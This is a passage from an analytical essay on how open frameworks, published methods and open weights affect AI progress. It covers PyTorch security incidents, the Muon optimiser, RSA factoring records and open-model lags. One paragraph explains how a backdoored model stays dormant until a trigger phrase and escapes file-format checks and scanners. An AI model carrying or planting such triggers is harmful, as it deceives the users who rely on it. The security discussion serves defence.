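The study is only indirect evidence about the speed of AI progress. It counts changes to code, and one change that halves the cost of training may matter more than a thousand small ones. It also compares two ways of running an open project, so it can't show what would have happened if Meta had kept PyTorch closed. It does support the narrower claim that chip makers invest more in a shared platform when no single company can shut them out. A wider choice of usable chips could make research cheaper and faster, but showing that would take a different study.

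### What is free software worth?

Nagle also estimated the economic value of widely used open-source programs, with Manuel Hoffmann and Yanuo Zhou, in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024). They estimated that writing all those programs again once would cost $4.15 billion, and that the cost would be $8.8 trillion if every company that uses them had to write its own replacement, according to the abstract, which Willison (2024) quotes. They also calculated that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do if open-source software did not exist. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for the larger figure.

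The second estimate is more than 2,000 times the first because it counts the same work again for each company. It assumes each company would write its own version, but many would more likely buy a commercial product, whose maker spreads the cost over all its customers, or do without. Many scientists, for example, relied on the proprietary program Matlab before free Python tools became good enough. So $8.8 trillion is better read as a ceiling on what companies would lose.

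The estimate covers open-source software in general and doesn't measure how much faster AI has advanced. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou attribute 96% of the larger value to 5% of open-source developers. PyTorch similarly has a huge number of users and a small core of people who do most of the work. Meta's employees made 71% of the changes to PyTorch over its history to 2024.

### Would research have been slower without PyTorch?

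If Meta had kept PyTorch to itself, researchers could still have used other free tools to compute gradients automatically. TensorFlow had been free since 2015, and Chainer, another open framework, already ran code immediately, although more slowly. PyTorch's contribution to the pace of research is therefore its advantage over the next-best free tool.

That difference was big enough to make most researchers switch, even though switching takes effort. Measurements of speed are mixed. *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* cites a 2022 study in which PyTorch took about 25% less time than TensorFlow to train a model, and an earlier one in which TensorFlow was faster on small images and PyTorch on large ones. The main gain was probably in researchers' time rather than computing time. TensorFlow later adopted the same style, which suggests that competition between open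 frameworks improved both.

A laboratory can build frontier models without relying on PyTorch. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, prefers JAX, Google's other framework, released in 2018, according to Metavert's *PyTorch vs JAX*. Accounts of what other laboratories use conflict. Metavert lists Anthropic among PyTorch's users, while *ML Framework Comparison* lists it among JAX's, though a large company may well use both. JAX is also open source, so its success shows that leading laboratories don't all need the same open tool, not that closed tools would have done as well.

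Closed software can also save time when many people use it. On Nvidia's chips, PyTorch relies on CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary system for programming them, and researchers have benefited enormously from having one standard way to use those chips. Some of the credit that advocates give to openness therefore belongs to standardization. But PyTorch's openness allowed Google, Intel and AMD to connect their own chips to it, and allowed students to start using it without a contract or a budget.

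Without any open frameworks, Google and Meta would probably still have had good internal tools, since they paid for most of the work on TensorFlow and PyTorch. Universities and small companies would have lost far more. Open platforms have probably done more to increase the number of people who can do AI research than to speed up the richest laboratories directly, although those laboratories hire some of these people and use their ideas.

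None of this tells us much about releasing model weights, since OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed, uses PyTorch too.

### A poisoned package

A shared platform looks most dangerous when it comes to security, because so many people depend on the same code. In December 2022, someone got malicious software into PyTorch installations without changing PyTorch's own code. PyTorch depends on a smaller package called torchtriton, which came from PyTorch's own download site. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install software. The installer gave PyPI priority, so users got the malicious package instead of the real one.

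PyTorch reported on 31 December that the fake package collected information about the computer, up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and the keys that give access to other machines, and sent them over the internet. According to Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022), the package's creator later denied any malicious intent and said that the data had been deleted.

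The damage could have been much worse. The impostor package reached only people who installed PyTorch's nightly build, an experimental version for testing, on Linux between 25 and 30 December. Even then, it ran only if their code loaded the Triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default. Within about a day of learning of the problem, the maintainers had warned users, withdrawn the affected builds and switched to a package with a new name. They also registered a harmless placeholder under the old name on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the attack.

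Anyone could have read PyTorch's source code that week and found nothing wrong, because the weakness was in how the software reached its users. Public scrutiny of code is little help against this kind of attack. The foundation has since set up a security working group that deals with such threats, but in January 2026 it still described the group as recently formed.

### A safe setting that wasn't

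The next case was a fault in PyTorch itself. Researchers share trained models as files, and the older file formats could hold instructions as well as numbers, so opening a stranger's model could run code hidden in it. PyTorch opens these files with a function called torch.load. Its "weights_only" setting is supposed to prevent such code from running, and was described as safe in PyTorch's documentation.

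In 2025 Ji'an Zhou showed that a malicious file could run code even with the recommended precautionary setting on, according to CERT.dk's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025). OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and lists every version up to 2.5.1 as vulnerable. Version 2.6.0 fixed it. In January 2026 the maintainers disclosed a second serious flaw in the same setting, and GCVE's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) also credits Zhou with finding it. Version 2.10.0 fixed that flaw.

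Advocates can fairly point out that the flaws were found and that the maintainers fixed them. But it is a little uncomfortable that one person is credited with finding both flaws, in a safety feature of software that most of the field uses. There are always far more people who can inspect open code than people who do. Yue and Nagle's data on PyTorch's history suggest that outsiders help more with finding problems than fixing them. People outside Meta filed 47% of the issues, which are mostly bug reports and requests, but made only 29% of the code changes.

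### One flaw or one fix for everyone

Suppose AI researchers were split equally among ten frameworks, each with as many flaws as PyTorch has now. There would be ten times as many flaws, each exposing a tenth as many people, so the average researcher would be no safer. Splitting up would, however, keep any single flaw from exposing everyone, and it would make each flaw less valuable to an attacker. But a common framework lets defenders pool their efforts. When one person finds a flaw, a single fix protects everyone who updates. The smallest of ten frameworks might have nobody looking for flaws.

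A common platform is probably more secure against ordinary bugs. It would do far worse against a poisoned update that nobody noticed for months, and the torchtriton attack was mild partly because it didn't affect the stable version. Much the same would be true of a closed platform with as many users, whose owner could also send one fix to everyone. Open code lets more people look for flaws, including attackers.

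The advantage of a single fix also depends on people installing it. A security advisory lists the versions at risk but not how many people still run them, so we can't tell from the dates of the PyTorch repairs when most users were safe. Scientists often keep an old version of a framework so that others can reproduce a published experiment, which also keeps that version's security flaws in use.

Changing the default avoids some of this. Hugging Face's Safetensors file format holds a short description of the weights followed by the raw numbers, and it can't run code. It is now the default on the Hugging Face hub, and tens of thousands of models use it, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). The PyTorch Foundation took over the format in April 2026, and its developers are working to build it into PyTorch. This is the best example here of a common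 platform improving security, because even users who had never heard of the problem benefited. People who open files in the older formats still depend on PyTorch's checks. The hub is also an attractive target for attackers, as an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed.

Safetensors does not protect against a backdoored model, which someone has trained to behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The harmful behaviour comes from the weights themselves, so a file that holds only numbers can still carry it, and a scanner that looks for hidden code will not detect it. Users can test the model before relying on it, but their tests may never include the trigger. Even if someone discovers the backdoor, no update to PyTorch can remove it.

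## Does publishing methods and code speed up AI progress?

PyTorch saves work that every laboratory would otherwise have to do for itself. Inventors give up more when they publish a new method, because keeping it secret might have put them ahead of everyone else, but researchers have often published anyway. In 2017, a team at Google published the transformer, the architecture behind almost all of today's language models, and OpenAI built GPT-1 on it a year later.

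When researchers publish a method and its code, others don't have to spend months finding the same method. They can combine it with their own ideas, and the combination may work better than either part. They also find mistakes. A method that works on small models may fail on large ones, and the field wastes less effort if the first group to discover this tells everyone else.

The main objection is about money: companies may spend less on looking for new methods if their rivals can copy them straight away.

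### An example with five laboratories

An example with invented numbers helps show what the answer depends on. Suppose five laboratories each find a different method in every round of research, and each method makes training 10% more efficient. After one round, a laboratory that knows only its own method trains 1.10 times as efficiently as before. If all five publish, each laboratory can use all five methods, and if the gains multiply, it trains 1.10⁵, or about 1.61, times as efficiently. After ten rounds, training is about 117 times as efficient as at the start if the laboratories publish, but only 2.6 times if they keep their methods secret.

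All of that advantage comes from the laboratories finding different things. If all five find the same method, they learn nothing new from each other's papers, and each improves by a factor of 1.10 whether or not they publish. If they find three different methods between them, sharing gives each a factor of 1.10³, about 1.33.

People change jobs and talk to friends, so secrets leak. Suppose each secret reaches the other four laboratories one round late. From the second round onwards, every laboratory gains one new method of its own and the four its rivals found a round earlier, so it improves by a factor of 1.61 per round, exactly as fast as if everyone published. But it always lacks its rivals' four newest methods, so it stays behind where it would be with publication by a factor of 1.10⁴, or about 1.46, which is slightly less than one round of progress. With leaks like these, publication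 gives every laboratory a one-time gain but doesn't make later progress any faster.

| Total improvement after | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, no leaks | 1.10 | 1.21 | 2.6 |
| Secret, leaks after one round | 1.10 | 1.77 | 80 |
| Published | 1.61 | 2.59 | 117 |
| Published, but all five find the same method | 1.10 | 1.21 | 2.6 |

Leaks also make the objection about money much stronger. Suppose publication leads companies to invest less, so that each method they find is worth less than 10%. Publication still produces faster progress than perfect secrecy unless the gain from each method falls below about 1.9%, because 1.019⁵ is about 1.10. But if secrets leak, even a fall from 10% to 9% is enough for the secretive laboratories to overtake those that publish in the ninth round.

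In practice, the gains from two methods don't always multiply, because both may fix the same inefficiency. A laboratory also needs people and chips to test the methods it reads about.

### Muon, from a speed contest to Kimi

For years, the standard optimiser for large language models was AdamW, which sets the size of each weight's change from that weight's own recent gradients. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a layer's weights as a matrix, or table of numbers, and adjusts the change to the matrix as a whole.

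A gradient often calls for big changes to a matrix in a few directions and tiny ones in the rest. Muon keeps the directions but makes the changes roughly equal in size. Take a two-by-two gradient with 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Plain gradient descent would move the weights 100 times as far in the first direction as in the second. Muon replaces both numbers with approximately 1, so the weaker direction gets as much attention as the stronger. (In practice it works on a running average of recent gradients.)

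Keller Jordan and six collaborators released the Muon optimizer in 2024, with the code on GitHub. They tested it in public speed contests, where people compete to train a small model to a fixed score in the least time. In one contest, the model must sort small images from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. Muon cut the record for reaching 94% accuracy from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip, according to PyPI's *Muon optimizer*. In a contest to match the smallest version of GPT-2, it improved the speed record by a factor of 1.35. Jordan's group also used it to train a model that matched the largest GPT-2 for $175 of computing. Anyone with suitable chips can check a record by rerunning the winning code, so false claims don't last long.

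None of this showed that Muon would work on a model thousands of times larger. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, paid for that test. By early 2025 it had used Muon to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights that uses 3 billion at a time, on 5.7 trillion tokens. As *MuonAll* (2025) explains, Moonshot had to add weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights so that they don't grow too large, and adjust the size of the updates for different parts of the model. Moonshot then released the model and checkpoints from its training. It later used a modified Muon for Kimi K2, the trillion-weight model it released in July 2025.

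Others can now build on both pieces of work. PyTorch includes Muon and lets users choose between Jordan's version and Moonshot's with a single option. Moonshot's version matches the typical size of AdamW's updates, so a lab that has already tuned AdamW can reuse those settings.

Outsiders also found limits that a speed contest would have missed. *Dion* (2025) examined how much computation Muon would add when training a model the size of Meta's Llama 3 405B. In theory it would add only 0.5%, but the existing code made many chips repeat the same work, so the real overhead would be higher. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on models of 30 billion and 72 billion weights. Muon did as well or better at the usual batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates). It kept improving with larger batches, while AdamW did not. Larger batches let a laboratory spread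 training over more chips. But AdamW worked better for one component of the 30-billion-weight model.

By September 2026, laboratories were increasingly using Muon to train large language models, according to *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026). A small group with little money had a good idea, and a company with far more computing power worked out how to use it at scale. Neither could easily have done the other's part. Muon may still have made little difference to the frontier, since it builds on older published optimisers and a closed laboratory may already have had something as good. Closed laboratories can also use Muon without telling anyone, so published work speeds them up even when they give nothing back.

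### Shared code and code-breaking

Published code speeds up whatever people use it for, which can include attacks. RSA, an encryption method that protects much of the internet, relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers when only their product is known. To track how difficult this is, researchers compete to factor a set of challenge numbers first issued in 1991.

One way to factor a number is to find two squares that differ by it. For 91, 10² − 3² works, so 91 = (10 − 3) × (10 + 3) = 7 × 13. For a number with hundreds of digits, nobody can find a suitable pair by trial and error. The best method in public use, the number field sieve, first collects billions of clues called relations, in a step known as sieving. It then solves a huge system of equations to combine some of them into squares.

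In 2020 a French and American team used CADO-NFS, free software written at a French public research institute, to factor a challenge number of 829 bits, or 250 digits. The calculation took the equivalent of 2,700 years on a single processor core, according to Phys.org's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020).

Six years later, Eric Lu of Cognition used the same software to beat the record, factoring an 862-bit number on 3 September 2026. Cognition's AI coding agents, Devin, helped him move the heaviest calculations to graphics chips and tune them. The main run took about two weeks and used 4,900 days of chip time, worth roughly $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Lu estimated that he made sieving about ten times cheaper than in the best previous public work. Later that month, Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic,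 factored an 896-bit number with the help of Claude and up to 2,048 graphics chips (Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026)).

Lu set the record without a new algorithm. Writing a number field sieve from scratch would have taken much more work, even with good coding agents. These agents also make published code easier to adapt to new purposes, so releasing code now probably speeds up other people's work more than it did in 2020.

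Neither record threatens the 2,048-bit keys in common use. Defenders need this kind of research because, according to Nadia Heninger, a member of the 2020 team, regular records are necessary for updating the recommended key sizes. But improved code can save as much work for a criminal trying to break an old, short key as for a researcher trying to find out when to retire it.

### What happened when biologists got access

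The cases of Muon and RSA can't show what would have happened without sharing. Economists have better evidence from biology, where access to some research materials changed while access to similar materials stayed the same.

Around 2000, a public project and the private company Celera were both sequencing the human genome. NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* explains that they used different techniques, so each reached some genes before the other. Celera restricted the use of the genes it sequenced first. These restrictions lasted up to two years, until the public project sequenced the same genes and made them free for anyone to use. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) compared later work on these genes with work on genes that had been public from the start. It found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development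 by 20 to 30%, and that the effect lasted after the restrictions ended.

This is strong evidence that restrictions slow follow-up work. But Williams compares the outcome with a world in which the same genes were public all along, so the result doesn't settle whether Celera should have given its data away. Celera might not have sequenced the genes so early, or at all, without the prospect of earning money from them.

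A study of laboratory mice comes closer to testing whether openness discourages new work. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health signed agreements that made certain genetically engineered mice cheaper for academics to use. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, linked mice to the papers about them and compared how follow-up research changed for mice the agreements affected and for mice they did not. This comparison removes trends common to both groups. They found that more new researchers started working with the affected mice after the agreements and explored a wider range of questions. They also found that scientists did not create fewer new mice.

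That last result is encouraging for advocates of openness, but academics often work for reputation, which grows when others use their mice. A company that wants to sell a better model than its rivals has much more to lose by sharing its work.

Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern studied biological resource centres, which keep living materials such as cell cultures and send samples to scientists who ask for them. They used citations to measure how far later researchers built on a discovery, and found that the centres increased its influence. In their slides, *A Penny for your Quotes?* (2007), they argue that without affordable access researchers have to repeat work others have already done. Stern told MIT News that producing knowledge doesn't necessarily mean others can use it.

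In the studies of mice and resource centres, scientists could already read the papers, so the effects came from access to the materials. The closest equivalent to those materials in AI research is working code, so these studies support releasing code with a paper more than publishing the paper alone.

Secrecy probably hinders research more in biology than in AI. A scientist who needs a particular gene can't switch to a different one, but a laboratory that can't use a rival's optimiser can choose another or invent its own. Access also tends to help biologists more, because a biologist who gets a mouse can usually start work, while someone who learns how to train a frontier model may still lack the chips to do it. The studies also measure how much research followed and how varied it was, not how soon the next big improvement came.

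### How much progress comes from better methods?

Publishing methods can speed up AI only as far as AI improves because of methods, and not just because companies buy more chips. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability, C. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b

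where F is the amount of calculation used in training. The number k measures how much capability rises with more calculation, and b covers everything else, mainly better algorithms and data.

Estimating k required families of models that differed in size but shared a training recipe. Only three families provided enough data, all of them versions of Meta's open-weight Llama. These gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

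At that rate, a result that takes 6,000 chips one year takes 1,000 of the same chips the next. Sustaining it would require six improvements the size of Muon's 1.35-fold improvement every year, since 1.35⁶ is about 6. Better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, slightly more than half of the 0.55 units a year the frontier was gaining.

The estimate is very rough, ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement depending on which Llama family is used to calculate k. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to 9. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that an earlier study by Ho and others put the figure at about 3.

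Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had assumed it used far more.

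Kaplan's examples are about pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Reinforcement learning is a better method, but it also uses a lot of computing, so only part of the gain comes from better ideas.

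There is clearly plenty of progress that publication could speed up. We can't tell from these figures how many of the improvements came from published work, because a secret method raises b as much as a public one.

### Less publishing, faster progress

The recent behaviour of the leading laboratories is the evidence that should worry advocates most. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture and mix of training text, which its GPT-3 paper had given. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of the company's pretraining loss. He explained in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the chart would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but that shared safety measures mattered more. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's chart and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data. They usually keep even the amount of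 computing they use secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

Ho and colleagues found that AI progress sped up, whereas it should have slowed by now if it depended on these companies publishing their methods. On their scale, the frontier advanced by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Their method for detecting such changes isn't very reliable, since it detected one in 38% of simulated histories in which nothing had changed. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* points out that progress on a separate measure, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

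Pretraining at OpenAI has also accelerated. The evaluation group METR estimates that the company's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, although capabilities have not improved at a matching pace (Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026)). OpenAI mainly credits long-term investment in research and computing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

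This rules out the strongest version of the speed claim, that the frontier can't keep advancing unless its leaders publish. But publishing may still speed up progress. Spending on chips and researchers rose sharply while publication declined, so progress could have accelerated even if secrecy was holding it back. The leading laboratories also started from a large stock of published research, and still learn from newer work such as Muon.

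AI companies' own secrecy suggests that sharing methods helps other developers, since a company has little reason to hide methods that its rivals couldn't use. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it "could accelerate other AI developers" (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)).

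How much publishing would speed up a company's rivals depends on how soon they would learn its methods anyway. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they couldn't follow the American lead. Chinese laboratories can train on American models' outputs, adopt techniques that American companies have already proved, and read researchers' blog posts. Secrets also leak through espionage and conversations at parties in San Francisco. The estimates cover much more than leaked methods, so they don't show on their own how quickly methods leak, but they do suggest that the leaders' secrecy is far from perfect.

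AI research therefore looks more like the example with leaks than the one without. If so, when the leading laboratories publish, improvements would arrive some months sooner and the laboratories behind them would benefit most, but the long-run rate of progress at the frontier might not rise much. It could even fall if companies responded by investing less. The case for publishing is stronger for universities and small groups, which often can't test their ideas at scale and would have little to sell if they kept them secret.

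Pachocki gives one reason to think that secrecy slows progress more than this. He says simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years. If many remain undiscovered, laboratories with different approaches would probably find different ones, which is when sharing helps most. But he also expects AI to find such ideas in large numbers, perhaps as soon as 2027. A company that can run thousands of AI systems as researchers may then need outside ideas much less, and if rival companies' systems approach problems in similar ways, they may all find the same methods.

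## What does releasing model weights add to the pace of progress?

In November 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its strongest model. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the model 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. Anyone with enough hardware could therefore download and run a model about as capable as the best closed models of three months earlier.

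Releasing a model's weights helps the people who download it, but doesn't by itself advance the frontier. Open weights could speed up progress at the frontier, help others catch up faster, or bring AI into everyday use sooner, and the evidence is different for each.

### Do open weights push the frontier forward?

Epoch AI found that American companies have built every model that has led its Capabilities Index since 2023. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 are nearly all Chinese, so they could only have advanced the frontier indirectly, through ideas that closed companies then used. Those companies keep their methods secret, which makes it very hard for outsiders to trace an idea from an open model into Claude or GPT-6.

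It is easier to ask which ideas depended on released weights. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has a new way of connecting its layers, the stages through which a model processes text. Normally, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. Moonshot's technique, Attention Residuals, lets a model learn how much to draw on the output of each earlier group of layers. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that, in Moonshot's experiments, a model with this design matched a standard one with 20% less training compute.

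The 20% saving is a benefit of open research rather than of releasing Kimi's weights. A closed company that wanted it would build the new connections into its own model and train that model from scratch, and Moonshot's published description would be enough to do this.

Paid access to a model is enough for plenty of work. Someone who designs better prompts, or software that lets a model use a web browser, mostly needs the model's text output. Weights matter more to researchers who want to change how a trained model behaves, compress it, or study its inner workings, as much safety research does.

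Open weights probably help most with post-training. A university that can't afford to train a large model from scratch can download one and try a new reinforcement learning method on it. Post-training has also become far more important to the leading companies. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites estimates that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026.

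A closed company could give outsiders some of the same opportunity for post-training research by selling fine-tuning as a service. But it would decide which training methods to support, and might not support a new one. On the other hand, its own researchers can run the same experiments on a better model with far more chips. Post-training research on open weights has probably contributed something to the frontier, but nobody has shown that the contribution is large.

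### How to measure a gap in months

Epoch AI measured how far open models lagged behind the leading model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It counted the days since the leading model had last been no better than the best open-weight model available. The lag averaged four months. It grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, and then it drops suddenly.

Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. On those scores, K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. But each score has a margin of error of several points, so Epoch AI resampled the test results many times and recalculated the scores. It treated an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule is lenient enough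 that a model two points behind can count as level. When Epoch AI instead required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

A rough calculation supports the longer figure. The average gap was 8 points, and according to Epoch AI the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so it gains 8 points in about seven months.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this may be too short. The leading companies sometimes hold back their strongest models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says that private tests may overstate the gap, since the people who run them often rent open models from hosting companies that may run them badly.

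The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided that problem by running Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. On a public test of fixing software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. The private test may be harder, but a buyer who looked only at the public one would badly underestimate the gap between the models.

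CAISI had earlier estimated that another open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking ability, as did Epoch AI in a later study listed in its *Open-weight models*.

| Evaluator | Model and ability tested | Months behind |
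|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open model each day, general ability | 4, or 6 on the strict rule |
| CAISI, reported by Digital Watch, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | About 3 |
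| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, general ability | About 6 |

It isn't clear that the gap is closing. Epoch AI estimated an average gap of three months and 7 points in October 2025, and its 2026 estimate was slightly larger. In hacking, however, UK AISI found that the lag was shorter than the six to ten months for earlier open models.

### Where Kimi K3 stands

Kimi K3 at first seemed to have almost closed the gap. When Moonshot launched it in July 2026, it scored 57 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of economically useful tasks, against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also beat both in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

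The lead in that headline soon reappeared. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that by September K3 had slipped from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's ranking as American companies released new models. Even among the benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, K3 had beaten Fable 5 on only 12 of 35, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought K3 was at least four months behind and probably six. He expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks, where Moonshot had run it at maximum effort.

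In November, K3.1 Pro scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Moonshot had been 3 points behind four months earlier, but the two gaps are not directly comparable. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* explains that Artificial Analysis had since changed the test so that companies could not train on most of it. Some of the wider gap comes from the new test and some from better American models.

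K3.1 Pro's results are also very uneven. In Moonshot's own tests, it nearly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on command-line tasks, 65.7 to 66.4, but scored less than half as much on another programming benchmark, 31.5 to 65.0. Arena, which ranks models by how they perform for real users, studied more than 17,500 sessions with K3.1 Pro. The model came first among open-weight models and 13th overall, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Raschka's figure of three months is therefore at the optimistic end of the range, and roughly four to seven months seems a safer summary for 2026.

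None of these numbers measures how much openness helps or hurts a developer's progress. Chinese companies have had trouble getting advanced chips, and they would have had the same trouble if their models were closed. Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Alibaba sold only as a service, scored 149.1 on Epoch AI's index in March 2026, no better than the open Kimi K2.6 scored a few weeks later.

### How much did distillation help?

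If open models stay close behind the frontier, the sharing of weights may not be the reason, because an open-weight developer can also catch up by distilling a closed model (training on its outputs). On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

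Suppose Moonshot would have been ten months behind without distillation and is six months behind with it. The four months it gained would come from Anthropic's research and access to Anthropic's service. Moonshot would have gained them even if it had kept K3 closed, so they aren't a benefit of open weights.

The Decoder sees K3's weak results at hacking as support for the accusation of copying. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Copying could well produce this result, because the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests and so give a copier fewer answers to train on. But a company may also choose not to teach its model to hack. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data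 from K3.1 Pro's training for safety reasons and estimates that this cut the model's score on one internal hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude clearly helped K3 but far from fully explains its performance. He points out that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the trend for Chinese models. That counts against a sudden boost from copying Claude, though earlier distillation may have helped set the trend.

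Better evidence may come as distillation gets harder. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October, and American companies increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning. Distilling a coding agent also takes more than copying its answers, because the most valuable part is now the practice environments in which it learned, which are easier to hide, according to Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. If it does, distillation will look more important in hindsight, but its effect will be hard to isolate because the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time.

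Open weights help developers catch up without relying on closed companies' services. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, reportedly trained its first model, Inkling, partly on the outputs of an older Kimi model. Anyone can generate such outputs on their own computers, where no supplier can cut them off.

### How much cheaper is it to use open models?

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, compared open and closed models using data from OpenRouter, a service through which customers can reach many companies' models. On release, open models achieved about 90% of the performance of closed ones, and they could quickly close the rest of the gap. They also cost 87% less to run. Yet closed models still handled nearly 80% of the tokens, according to MIT Sloan.

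Nagle and Yue then calculated that if customers switched from closed models to open ones that were observably better value, average prices would fall by more than 70%. Extending the calculation to the whole market, they found that switching would have saved customers an extra $24.8 billion in 2025.

This is an estimate of what customers could have saved, and no firm has reported saving it. The full amount assumes that benchmark scores reflect how well a model does a customer's own work, but open models tend to do worse on tests their developers haven't seen. It also assumes that OpenRouter's customers are typical, but they are developers who can switch models easily. A bank that has spent months checking a closed model for legal and security problems would have to check the new one too, and could reasonably keep the closed model if the new check cost more than switching would save. The closed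 companies might also have cut their prices rather than lose so many customers.

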